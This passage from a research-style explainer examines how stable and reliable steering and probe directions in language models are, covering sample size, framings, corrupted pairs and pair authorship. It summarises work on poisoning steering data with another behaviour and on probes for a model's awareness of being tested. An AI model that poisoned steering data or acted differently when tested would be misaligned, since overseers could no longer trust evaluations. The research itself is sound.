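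These similarities are low, but they don't show that harmfulness and refusal are unrelated. Even 0.1 is several times the typical similarity between two random directions in a model with thousands of dimensions.

### Which remedies require naming the nuisance first?

Researchers can deal with a nuisance when they build the pairs, after they compute the direction, or when they test it. Most of the methods require them to suspect the nuisance beforehand.

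| Remedy | Example | Must someone name the nuisance beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pairs | Computing the direction under every assignment of answer letters | Yes |
| Projecting out a known direction | Removing the topic direction from the steering vector | Yes, and its direction must be known |
| Projecting with the help of other concepts | Discarding directions along which other concepts vary more | No, but the other concepts must vary in the nuisance |
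| Splitting the direction into parts | Removing parts that turn out to be unwanted | No, but someone must recognise them afterwards |
| Re-encoding at test time | Reassigning the answer letters with the vector frozen | Yes |

Re-encoding reveals a nuisance but doesn't remove it. Yuan and Vlachos's test on questions that the model already answers correctly works similarly, but it changes the questions instead of the labels. It can expose an unsuspected preference for one label, as long as that label is wrong for some of the questions.

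Projection can remove a nuisance and leave little of use. Gao and colleagues identified the part of their NormBank vectors that most directly affects the scores of the answer letters. This part contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect on the old letters. Removing it eliminated almost all of the letter effect, but also reduced the already small effect on the intended meaning by about two-thirds. The vector had contained little that could steer the judgement at that layer.

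Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, split a direction into parts without deciding in advance what to look for. They matched each positive activation with the most similar negative one and computed the difference between them. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns a limited set of directions and rebuilds each difference from a few of them. To interpret each direction, they steered the model with it and had a language model describe how the responses changed.

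One test used unsafe responses as the positive texts and safe responses as the negative texts. The resulting "unsafe" direction also contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The interpretation still depends on a language model's judgement, and a component with no visible effect on the sampled responses could be missed.

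The method also needs the concept and the nuisance to vary separately. Suppose every difference in a pair set is (2, 1), where the first number tracks the concept and the second tracks a nuisance. No calculation on these differences alone can separate the concept from the nuisance, because a single feature that changes both numbers would produce the same data. Separating them requires pairs in which the ratio between the two numbers varies, other concepts to compare with, or a person who knows what the second number means.

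## How many pairs does a stable direction need?

A direction is stable if a second set of pairs, written in the same way, would give nearly the same one. The number of pairs this takes depends on how large the noise is compared with the difference the pairs share. Adding pairs reduces the noise in the mean difference but doesn't remove unintended differences that recur across the pairs.

### How agreement grows with the number of pairs

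Suppose each difference is a fixed vector d plus noise that averages to zero and is independent from pair to pair. The vector d contains the concept and any consistent side difference. Let |d| be its length and V the average squared length of the noise vector (the total variance). The mean of n differences is then d plus noise with a squared length of about V/n.

Now take two directions, each computed from its own n pairs. Their cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the two leftover noise vectors are nearly at right angles to d and to each other, so the dot product is about |d|². Each direction has a squared length of about |d|² + V/n. This gives

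agreement ≈ |d|² / (|d|² + V/n) = 1 / (1 + r/n), with r = V/|d|².

The ratio r is the number of pairs at which the agreement reaches 0.5. An agreement of 0.9 takes 9r pairs, 0.95 takes 19r and 0.99 takes 99r.

Split-half agreement compares two directions, each computed from half of the pairs, so it understates the stability of the direction computed from all of them. If the halves agree at c, the predicted agreement between directions from two full sets is 2c/(1 + c), which turns 0.80 into 0.89. Psychologists have used the same correction since 1910 to predict how reliable a test becomes when they double its length.

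Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved a related result in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors, which separate examples of a concept from random examples. Under mild conditions, the total variance of such a vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. If the vector is a difference of means, its total variance is exactly the variance of the random examples' activations divided by N, the counterpart of V/n. In experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, the variance fell at roughly this rate for images, text and tabular data.

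This result covers only the effect of adding random images, because Wenkmann and Garreau held the concept examples fixed. A widely used image collection has only about 50 examples per concept, and adding random images can't remove the error that comes from the choice of those 50. With contrast pairs, each new pair adds an example to each side of the contrast.

### A test on a thousand concepts

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) published figures that can be used to test the formula. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as truthfulness and lying. Each story has a partner on the other side with the same setup, genre and language. They computed mean differences in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and measured how well directions from separate samples agreed.

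They did not fit the formula themselves. The predictions below apply the formula to their median figures, with r = 11 chosen to match the agreement at eight stories per side. The last column gives the r that each measurement implies on its own.

| Stories per side | How they drew the two sides | Measured agreement | Predicted with r = 11 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Independently | 0.39–0.47 | 0.42 | 9–13 |
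| 128 | Independently | 0.91–0.93 | 0.92 | 10–13 |
| 250 | As matched partners | 0.988–0.990 | 0.96 | 2.5–3 |
| 500 | As matched partners | 0.994–0.995 | 0.98 | 2.5–3 |

The formula predicts the agreement at 128 stories well but underestimates it for the two larger samples, probably because the sampling changed. For the smaller samples, Scherbakov and colleagues drew the two sides independently, so one side could contain more Russian letters and the other more English fables. For the larger ones, they kept each story with its partner, so the effects of setup, genre and language cancelled. The two matched samples imply the same r, as they should under the formula if matching explains the difference.

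On this reading, matching removed about three-quarters of the noise variance. Reaching an agreement of 0.95 would take about 57 matched pairs, or about 209 stories per side if they were drawn independently. Measuring the agreement of small matched samples would test this directly, but Scherbakov and colleagues report it only for the larger ones. Matching helps because both sides have the same setups, since the pairing itself doesn't affect a mean difference.

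### Good classification from an unstable direction

With eight stories per side, two directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the median AUROC on held-out stories was 0.81–0.93, depending on the model. With 128 stories, the median AUROC was 0.985–0.997.

An inaccurate direction can classify well because it keeps much of the gap between the two sides. If two directions have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, then by the formula each has a cosine of √0.43, or about 0.66, with the direction that unlimited stories would give. If the two sides are 4 standard deviations apart along that direction and the variation is bell-shaped, the AUROC is 0.998. If stories also vary equally in every direction, the gap along the inaccurate direction is still 2.6 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.97. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and the leftover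 noise tends to lie along the directions that vary most, which may be why the measured values were lower.

A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a direction is stable. Eight stories may be enough for a rough classifier, but a study that compares directions across concepts or layers needs many more.

The number also depends on the concept. All five contrasts about leadership styles were among the fastest third to converge in every model, while truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5%. Directions converged more slowly when the two sides used similar words. This similarity alone predicted how concepts ranked by convergence speed, with a rank correlation of 0.59–0.65. Sides with similar vocabularies probably have a smaller d, and so a larger r. But a direction that converges faster isn't necessarily better, because d includes any consistent difference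 in vocabulary.

A small pilot can show which concepts will need more stories. Across concepts, the AUROC of a direction built from eight stories per side had a rank correlation of 0.77–0.82 with the agreement between directions later built from 250.

### How many pairs steering needs

Braun measured how closely directions from small sets of pairs match those from a larger set, using 36 of the behaviours from Perez and colleagues' datasets and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For each behaviour, he computed a reference direction from 500 pairs and compared it with directions from random subsets, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity to the reference direction exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough.

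These values are higher than the agreement between independent sets would be, because the reference includes the subset's own pairs and shares their noise. Under the formula, the cosine similarity of a subset of n pairs with such a reference is

√[(1 + r/500) / (1 + r/n)].

A value of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies an r of about 31, and directions from two independent sets of 100 pairs would have an agreement of only 0.76. A value of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies an r of about 24, and directions from two independent sets of 150 would have an agreement of 0.86. With r = 24, reaching an agreement of 0.95 would take about 460 pairs in each set.

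Braun also found that directions for more steerable behaviours tended to converge faster, and that the individual differences for those behaviours were more consistent. A small r produces both effects, since a single difference has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + r) with d. The link between these effects and steerability is a separate empirical finding.

Steering usually stops improving before the direction stops changing. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models using vectors from different numbers of pairs. On held-out questions from the same datasets, steering improved little beyond about 80 to 100 pairs. Vectors from 160 pairs performed almost identically to vectors from five times as many.

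Other recent experiments showed similar plateaus. In *VSPO* (2026), scores for a steering vector meant to make answers more expert rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steers reasoning models that often fail to finish after pruning (the removal of some of their weights). In one test, steering raised the share of runs that finished from 34.2% to 53–58%, and 50 samples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set.

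The formula may explain why the plateau comes early. Adding pairs reduces the noise in the vector but doesn't change its average push along d. A vector from few pairs is also longer, because its squared length is about |d|² + V/n. With r = 11, a vector from one pair is about 3.5 times as long as d, and most of it is noise.

Hao and colleagues' measurements of side effects fit this explanation. They steered at a fixed strength and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Vectors from a single pair lowered the average score by 31% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one. With five pairs, the smaller model scored slightly above its unsteered level, and the larger model's score fell by 9%. The larger model's loss stayed between 7% and 14% as the number of pairs increased to 89.

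In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) observed that the raw difference vector between positive and negative activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got shorter as they added examples, but steering improved. Vectors from more examples also tolerated stronger steering before answer quality collapsed. Anyone who compares sample sizes at a fixed multiplier is therefore also comparing vectors of different lengths.

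Hao and colleagues also wrote 540 questions that resembled real user requests. Their vectors had no clear effect on these, even when computed from many pairs. Using more pairs also cannot remove an effect of wording that every pair shares.

### Pairs that are not independent

The formula counts independent pairs, and a dataset may contain far fewer of them than rows. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. When the researchers split the data by speaker, the two directions for "angry" had a cosine similarity of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". For "happy", the figures were 0.60 and 0.59.

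More recordings of the same ten people would not average out the peculiarities of their voices. A random split of the recordings could hide this problem, because both halves would contain the same speakers. Shared speakers also accounted for roughly a third of the similarity between the directions for different emotions. Written pairs that reuse a few templates could have the same problems, so each template or author should appear in only one half.

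Split-half agreement also helps interpret the cosine similarity between two concepts' directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits the patients into halves to estimate the highest cosine similarity to expect between two noisy directions. Under the formula, noise multiplies the true cosine similarity by √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ measure how well separate estimates of each direction agree at the same sample size. If both are 0.5, a measured similarity of 0.45 implies a true similarity of 0.9.

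### Mislabelled and corrupted pairs

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong pairs affect steering. They used six behaviours, including power-seeking and myopic reward, and three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they corrupted up to 40% of 800 pairs, computed a vector from all 800, and tested it on 200 clean questions. Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10–20% of the pairs, but more corruption could weaken it severely.

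If a fraction p of the pairs consists of random text, those pairs contribute nothing on average, and the mean difference shrinks from d to (1 − p)d. If the positive and negative sides are swapped in a fraction p, those pairs contribute −d on average, and the mean difference becomes (1 − 2p)d. Swapping 20% of the pairs leaves 60% of the vector's length, and swapping 40% leaves 20%. Neither error changes the direction of the mean difference, provided fewer than half the pairs are swapped.

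The measurements showed the same pattern. Random text hardly changed the vector's direction and usually had little effect on steering. Swapped pairs shortened the vector much more than they changed its direction, and beyond 20% they weakened steering for most behaviours. Anderson and colleagues note that retuning the steering strength could almost entirely make up for this weakening.

Swapped pairs lower the agreement more when there are fewer pairs. They shrink the common part of the differences without shrinking the noise, which increases r. If r is 11 in a clean set, swapping 20% of the pairs raises it to about 32, so reaching the same agreement takes about three times as many pairs. With 800 pairs, the agreement would still be 0.96, but with 50 it would fall from 0.82 to 0.61.

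Pairs for a different behaviour do more damage because they all shift the vector in the same direction. If 30% of the pairs express an unrelated behaviour and their difference vectors are as long as the others, the vector turns by about 23 degrees. In the experiments, steering with the corrupted vector often promoted the injected behaviour too. Anderson and colleagues warn that an attacker could add such pairs unnoticed, since the intended behaviour may change little. Repeating the test with about 8,000 pairs reduced the variation between runs but not the effect of the corruption.

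Replacing each side's average with a robust one that gives less weight to activations far from the centre restored nearly all of the lost steering when up to 30% of the pairs were corrupted with random text or swapped. It was less dependable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. When wealth-seeking data was corrupted with power-seeking examples, the robust average treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers and moved the vector further toward power-seeking. Most of the other robust averages tested did little better than the ordinary mean.

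## How much does the direction change with the wording around the pairs?

Many pairs express the concept through a framing, such as an instruction or a scenario. All the pairs in a set usually share the same framing, which another researcher would have worded differently, and adding pairs doesn't average out the effect of that wording. In an experiment on evaluation awareness, changing only the framing turned the direction by 68 degrees on average and could reverse the apparent effect of model size. In other experiments, changing the text around the pairs hardly affected the direction. The main difference is that the changed text expressed the concept in the first experiment but not in the others.

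### One concept in 36 framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six evaluation framings, which describe a test, and six deployment framings, which describe ordinary use. One evaluation framing describes a supervised trial that people watch live. The deployment framings include a private chat that nobody records or grades, a request that reaches the model through an app, and one step in a longer job for a user. Noël paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, giving 36 pairs, and put the same task texts in every framing. Each pair's direction is the mean difference between the activations under its two framings, with activations averaged over each prompt's tokens.

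In ten models with up to 7 billion parameters, directions from the same framing pair but separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different framing pairs. Using only the last token instead of the average over tokens gave similar values (0.98 and 0.35), so the gap isn't explained by long framings contributing many tokens to the average.

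The value of 0.9995 is high because every pair contains the same two framings, so the differences hardly vary from one task text to the next. A single text gives a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the direction from the full set. The noise ratio r is about 0.015, compared with 11 for independently drawn stories. Braun saw the same effect when he added instructions to his pairs. For most behaviours, directions from only ten pairs then had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction from the full set. Split-half agreement in such cases shows only that the direction is reproducible for one particular wording.

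Noël also estimated that about 27% of the directions' variance is common to all framing pairs, 40% depends on the evaluation framing and 32% on the deployment framing. If these parts are perpendicular, two directions should have a cosine similarity of about 0.67 when they share the evaluation framing, 0.59 when they share the deployment framing, and 0.27 when they share neither. The average over all combinations is 0.37, which matches the measured value. Two researchers working independently would probably share neither framing, so 0.27 is a better estimate than 0.37 of how similar their directions would be.

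Varying the wording helps. By the same arithmetic, if each researcher averaged over six evaluation framings and six deployment framings of their own, the expected cosine similarity would rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.40/6 + 0.32/6), or about 0.70. This assumes that their framings vary about as much as Noël's.

Some of the disagreement may come from the concept itself, not just its wording. A private chat and a step in an automated job are both ordinary use, but they have little else in common. A direction found by contrasting tests with chats may partly represent conversation, and one found by contrasting tests with automated jobs may partly represent work on a task.

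### Are larger models more aware of tests?

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concluded that linear probes can extract evaluation awareness from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Later studies compared the scores of different models to find out whether evaluation awareness grows with size. Noël used the same kind of score. Each direction has to separate 400 prompts from a public dataset, some of them multiple-choice test questions and some of them real user requests. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. (The two kinds of prompts also differ in format, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that such probes mostly respond to the structured format of benchmarks.)

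The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three framing pairs. All three pairs use the supervised trial as the evaluation framing and differ only in the deployment framing. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in a longer job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
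| Request through an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would have concluded that larger models are more aware of tests if they had written only the first framing, and the opposite if they had written only the last. Across all 36 framing pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Every evaluation framing gave a positive correlation when paired with some deployment framings and a negative one when paired with others.

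Correlations over four models are weak evidence. They need to exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of the 36 do, about as many as chance would produce. But noise from the choice of test prompts doesn't fully explain the scores. Noël split the 400 prompts into halves and computed the slope of score against model size separately for each half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after the usual correction for halving. Each framing pair therefore orders these four models in its own reproducible way, but that order is little evidence of how size affects scores in general.

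In two other model series, some correlations were also positive and others negative. They ranged from −0.62 to +0.999 across six Qwen3 models and from −0.84 to +0.995 across four OLMo-2 models. Most were positive (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2), so a randomly chosen framing pair would usually have suggested that awareness grows with model size.

### Generalizability theory

Noël used generalizability theory to measure how much a score depends on the model and how much on the framing. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s for tests whose results depend on how they are given. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, for example, applies it to creativity tests, where a person's score can change with the raters, the type of task and the individual items. These sources of variation are called facets. Noël's experiment tests models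 instead of people, and its facets are framings and items.

Suppose two models get the following scores under two framings.

| | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Model B | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Each score is the sum of four parts. The first is the overall average, 0.15. The model effect is +0.02 for A and −0.02 for B, and the framing effect is +0.01 for framing 1 and −0.01 for framing 2. The remainder is the interaction between model and framing. For model A under framing 1, it is 0.21 − 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.01 = +0.03.

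The interaction between model and framing can change which model scores higher, whereas the framing effect moves both scores by the same amount. For example, model A leads by 0.10 under framing 1 but trails by 0.02 under framing 2. If both models answered a thousand more items under framing 1, A would still appear to lead by 0.10, because the interaction is the same for every item. Averaging over more framings helps because their interactions with the models partly cancel.

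A variance component is the variance of one of these parts. Let M be the variance of the model effects, F the variance of the interaction between models and framings, I that of the interaction between models and items, and R the variance of what is left. If a researcher averages each model's scores over k framings and n samples of items, then

generalizability coefficient = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

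The coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. It ranges from 0, where the scores contain no information about how the models differ, to 1, where any other choice of framings and items would order the models the same way. The conventional minimum is 0.80.

The formula assumes the framings are a random sample of those a researcher could have used. According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, this is appropriate when researchers want to generalise beyond the levels they tested, which here are the framings. Claims about evaluation awareness normally generalise in this way, because they are about models rather than one paragraph of instructions.

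### Why more framings help and more items don't

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one framing pair and one sample of items, the design used in the published studies, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. The largest model had the highest score under 14 of the 36 framing pairs, and the smallest model did under 11.

Noël's figures also determine the size of the main components. In units where M is 1, F is about 46 and I is about 3.4, with the items divided into four blocks. With one framing pair and unlimited items, the terms I/n and R/(kn) disappear, and the coefficient is 1/(1 + 46), or 0.021, which is hardly better than 0.018. With four item blocks and unlimited framing pairs, it is 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54. As a more practical comparison, ten times as many items would give 0.021, while ten framing pairs would give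 about 0.15.

The coefficient would stay below 0.80 even with unlimited framings, because the four models hardly differ once their scores are averaged over all framings. Those averages span only 0.023, whereas the published scores for the same models span 0.102. Noël's estimate of about nine framings per comparison assumes that the true differences are as large as the published ones. The published spread is 4.4 times as wide, so the variance is about 20 times as large. With M = 20, k = 9 and n = 4, the formula gives roughly 0.75, close to the conventional 0.80.

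This assumption is generous, since the published scores come from a single framing, so they include its interaction with each model. On OLMo-2, where the models differed more, Noël didn't need the assumption, and the formula gave a requirement of ten framings. But the 36 framing pairs combine only 12 framings, so they aren't independent. When Noël analyzed the Qwen2.5 models more strictly, treating the evaluation and deployment framings as separate facets, the requirement rose to 56 evaluation framings.

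These numbers are all imprecise. The main analysis uses four models from one series, and Noël wrote all the framings, so the size of F depends partly on how different he made them. The coefficient for a single framing pair was 0.07 in Qwen3 and 0.26 in OLMo-2. But in every series, the interaction with framings was 2.1 to 13.4 times as large as the interaction with items. The advice to add framings before items is therefore better supported than any particular number of framings.

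Other choices, which published descriptions often don't specify, can matter as much as the framing. These include which layers count toward the maximum, which tokens to leave out of the average, and how a file marks the end of a line. Noël tried 12 versions of the method that all fit one published description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, the line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result.

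### Two published results, reanalysed

Noël then re-examined two studies that had reported opposite relationships between evaluation awareness and model size. One covered 15 models from four families and found a correlation of 0.60 between score and size. Taking the best score across many layers raises it somewhat even without a real signal, and the increase is larger for models with more layers. Noël estimated this increase and subtracted it from each score, and the correlation fell only to 0.56. He couldn't test how the correlation depends on the framing because that would have required rerunning models with up to 70 billion parameters.

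The other study covered 11 models from three families and reported that the layer with the highest score shifts in relative depth as models get larger. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%, because several layers had nearly the same score. A shift with size may exist, but these measurements are too imprecise to show it. One of the study's scores was also lower than the average for directions with scrambled labels.

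Noël attributes the disagreement between the two studies to their framings, because both published correlations fall within the range across his 36 framing pairs (−0.99 to +0.94). This is weak evidence, since almost any correlation would fall within that range. The studies also tested mostly different models, and for one of them, the sign of the correlation depends on how two of the published data files should be read. Wording could explain the disagreement, but the reanalysis doesn't establish this.

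Noël's experiment casts doubt on one explanation for the unusually high scores of the small Qwen models. The 15-model study left the Qwen family out of its main analysis because of these scores, and cited reports that the models had seen benchmark questions in training. If that exposure explained the scores, the small models should score high under any framing, but in Noël's experiment they outscored the large ones under exactly half of the framing pairs.

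### When the added text is the same on both sides

Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions changed much less across five formats for presenting their stories. The model read each story on its own, as a user's message, or as an assistant's reply. In the other two formats, a description of the contrast came first, either directly before the story or in the user's request. The average cosine similarity between directions from different formats was 0.90–0.98 in all three models.

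Scherbakov and colleagues added the same text to both sides of a pair, even when it named the concept and its opposite. They also averaged only over the story's tokens, so the added text couldn't create a contrast. In Noël's experiment, the framing expressed the concept and the task text stayed the same. The two results don't conflict, because Noël changed the text that creates the difference between the sides, while the text Scherbakov and colleagues changed mostly cancels out.

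Scherbakov and colleagues made a comparison closer to Noël's test by changing the stories themselves. They compared directions from stories in one genre, such as fables or diaries, with directions for the same concepts from the other nine genres, and the median cosine similarity was about 0.92. When they compared one language with the other four, it was about 0.95. Noise from the limited number of stories would explain only a small part of the difference from 1. Both values are far above 0.37, probably because each set contains many different stories instead of one repeated framing.

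The directions most sensitive to format were for contrasts in how a text is written or reasoned, such as verbosity versus terseness, working backward from a goal, and whether the speaker mentions its training. The most stable were for emotional and moral contrasts, such as comforting versus tormenting. The same concepts tended to be sensitive in all three models, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Scherbakov and colleagues propose that a new format changes the style the model predicts for the rest of the text, so the directions that represent style change too.

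How much a direction changed with the format was unrelated to how many stories it needed to converge (the rank correlation was at most 0.13 in absolute value). A direction can therefore converge with few stories and still change with the format, which a check on sample size won't detect.

### Different directions with similar steering effects

A large change in direction doesn't always change the effect of steering. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors from seven types of prompts for each of 36 behaviours. The multiple-choice questions stayed the same, but each type added a different combination of one or more of these elements: an answer letter or word at the end, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples.

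The cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Much of this range reflects where the researchers read the activations. They read them at the answer when the prompt had one appended, and at the last token before the answer when it didn't. The model does different work at these positions, since it is predicting an answer at one and processing a given answer at the other. Vectors from the four prompt types with an appended answer had cosine similarities of 0.25–0.86 with one another. The highest values, 0.61–0.86, were between the three types that combined the answer with instructions, examples or both.

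All seven types of vectors raised the average preference for the intended answer, and none was consistently best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others too, and the correlation across behaviours was above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types.

Different vectors can have similar effects. Suppose only the first of three numbers affects the answer. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) have a cosine similarity of 9/25, or 0.36, but adding either one raises the first number by 3. The other numbers could still affect something else. Whether the real vectors share a useful part in this way is untested.

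The similarity also holds only for averages. When Braun compared the effects on individual questions, the correlations between prompt types were much more mixed. The vectors from worked examples alone had negative correlations with several other types, so they tended to work best on the questions where those types worked worst. All of these results come from one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and from questions with two possible answers.

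### Text pairs and image pairs

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* makes a larger change by replacing the text with images. For each of eight concepts, the researchers built one vector from a hundred pairs of short phrases and another from a hundred pairs of edited images, such as the same person edited to look happier or sadder. They used three models that generate both text and images with the same weights.

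In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the text and image vectors for emotion had a cosine similarity of 0.47. Five of the eight concepts had values between 0.14 and 0.60, well above the ±0.03 expected from random directions. The other three (size, distance and left versus right) had values close to zero. In a second model, Liquid, the highest value was 0.51. In a third, Emu3.5, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular for every concept except colour.

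Text pairs and image pairs don't generally yield matching vectors, but the vectors often work in place of each other. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had on average 84% of the effect of image vectors when steering images, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors when steering text. In Emu3.5, text vectors steered images slightly better than image vectors did, even though the two had almost no geometric similarity. However, the image vectors in that model were weak, which makes them easy to match. Each vector was also tested over the range of strengths it tolerated, and the transferred vectors often needed greater strengths. Across models and concepts, cosine similarity predicted successful transfer only moderately (rank correlation 0.38).

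### The same problem in word embeddings

Gender directions in word embeddings depended on wording before language model probes existed. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) used the same Google News embedding and ten word pairs as Bolukbasi and colleagues. They used each pair separately to measure whether 320 professions lean male or female. By one common measure, "surgeon" leans male with she/he but female with woman/man.

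Over all the professions, the agreement between the ten pairs (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.29–0.45, depending on the measure of bias. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned towards the same gender with all ten pairs under the two measures based on a gender direction, and fewer than 15% did under a measure based on neighbouring words. In 66–71% of cases, switching to another pair changed a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores of common words. Most of the shifts were therefore larger than the very small ones that can change the sign of a score near zero.

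The pairs were also unreliable on words with an expected gender. Zhang and colleagues tested them on animal names with a fixed gender, such as "lioness", and on character traits stereotypically associated with men or women. Average agreement with the expected gender was only 0.17–0.42. With the pair woman/man, the measure based on neighbouring words classified "bull" as female.

Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs to find their gender direction, but combining pairs doesn't remove what they all share, such as being in lower case. When Zhang and colleagues capitalised the pairs, the agreement between a pair's direction and that of its capitalised version averaged only 0.39–0.43, and for gal/guy it was 0.03.

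## Does it matter who writes the pairs?

Noël wrote all 12 of his framings, so his experiment measures how much a direction varies with one author's wording. A different author may also have a different idea of the concept. In a study of more than a thousand concepts, having another language model write the text turned the typical direction by about 30 degrees but hardly affected classification. Faulty pairs are a more serious problem. When people checked model-written pairs, all ten that they rated for one concept were faulty.

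### Four kinds of author

Most pairs come from a researcher writing by hand, a fill-in-the-blank template, another language model, or the studied model answering under opposing instructions.

| Author | Tends to hold fixed | Tends to let in |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, by hand | Whatever the researcher thought of matching | The researcher's own idea of the concept, and the accidents of a few pairs |
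| Template | Every word outside the gap | Everything else that distinguishes the words in the gap |
| Another language model | Topic, setting and format, if the request specifies them | The model's habits and associations |
| The studied model | The question and the writer | Differences in tone, length and content between the replies |

Hand-written sets are usually small, like the 16 pairs from Heidari and colleagues, so the choice of each pair can matter, as it did with the gender pairs. Templates give more control, but the direction can depend on the wording that every pair shares.

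A language model can easily vary the subject and the style, though its texts may still lack variety and overstate the concept, as those of Perez and colleagues did. A model that writes its own replies at least produces the kind of text researchers want to monitor or steer, but it has to follow both instructions. If it refuses to be malicious and researchers keep the refusal as a malicious reply, the direction will partly represent refusal.

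### A thousand concepts from short definitions

Scherbakov and colleagues, whose stories were the source of the earlier figures on convergence and formats, had language models do almost all of the writing. The only human input for each of their 1,036 pairs of opposites was a definition of one or two sentences, which they also drafted with help from language models. For example, the definition for the pair contrasting genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking describes one agent that works toward the intended objective and another that finds ways to get the credit without achieving it.

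Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the stories from the same instructions. For every definition, each model wrote in five languages and ten genres, including diaries, fables and news reports. For each combination of language and genre, it invented ten setups and wrote two stories from each, one per side. Each model therefore wrote 500 stories per side for every definition. The full set has 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500, or 48 cents per concept pair.

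The shared setup keeps the characters and the course of events the same in both stories, but it can't remove other traits that the generator associates with one side. If a model tends to give honest characters a happy ending, for example, most of its honesty pairs will also differ in how pleasant the ending is.

### When another model writes the text

To test whether it matters which of two models wrote the stories, Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from one model's stories and used them to classify the other's. The median AUROC was 0.993–0.998 in the three models they studied. In a stricter comparison, they tested two directions on the same stories. One direction was computed from other stories by the model that wrote the test stories, and the other from stories by the second model, with 375 stories per side for each. The median difference in AUROC was at most 0.002.

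The directions themselves agreed less well, with a median cosine similarity of about 0.87 in all three models, compared with about 0.95 for a change of language and 0.92 for a change of genre. Noise explains almost none of the disagreement, because directions from random halves of the full set, which are the same size as the sets compared here, agreed almost perfectly. As with the directions computed from few stories, classification is hardly worse, because a direction at this angle keeps most of the gap between the two sides.

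A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much a second generator helps. The model assumes that each generator's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that generator, and that the specific parts are equally long and orthogonal to the shared part and to each other. A cosine similarity of 0.87 between two generators' directions then means that the specific part makes up 13% of each direction's squared length. Averaging the directions from two generators halves the squared length of the specific part and leaves the shared part unchanged. If two research teams each used two generators, with none in common, their averaged directions should have a cosine similarity of 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.13/2), or about 0.93.

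Directions from independent teams would probably agree less than these did. Both generators received the same definitions and the same two worked examples, a Russian speech and a Japanese diary entry, so some of the agreement comes from this shared material. Two generators are also too few to show how much language models in general differ as writers of pairs.

Qwen3-8B showed no sign of responding differently to text from a related model. A larger Qwen3 model wrote half of the stories in the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, but directions from the two generators' stories agreed about as closely in Qwen3-8B (0.870) as in Llama (0.865) and Gemma (0.873).

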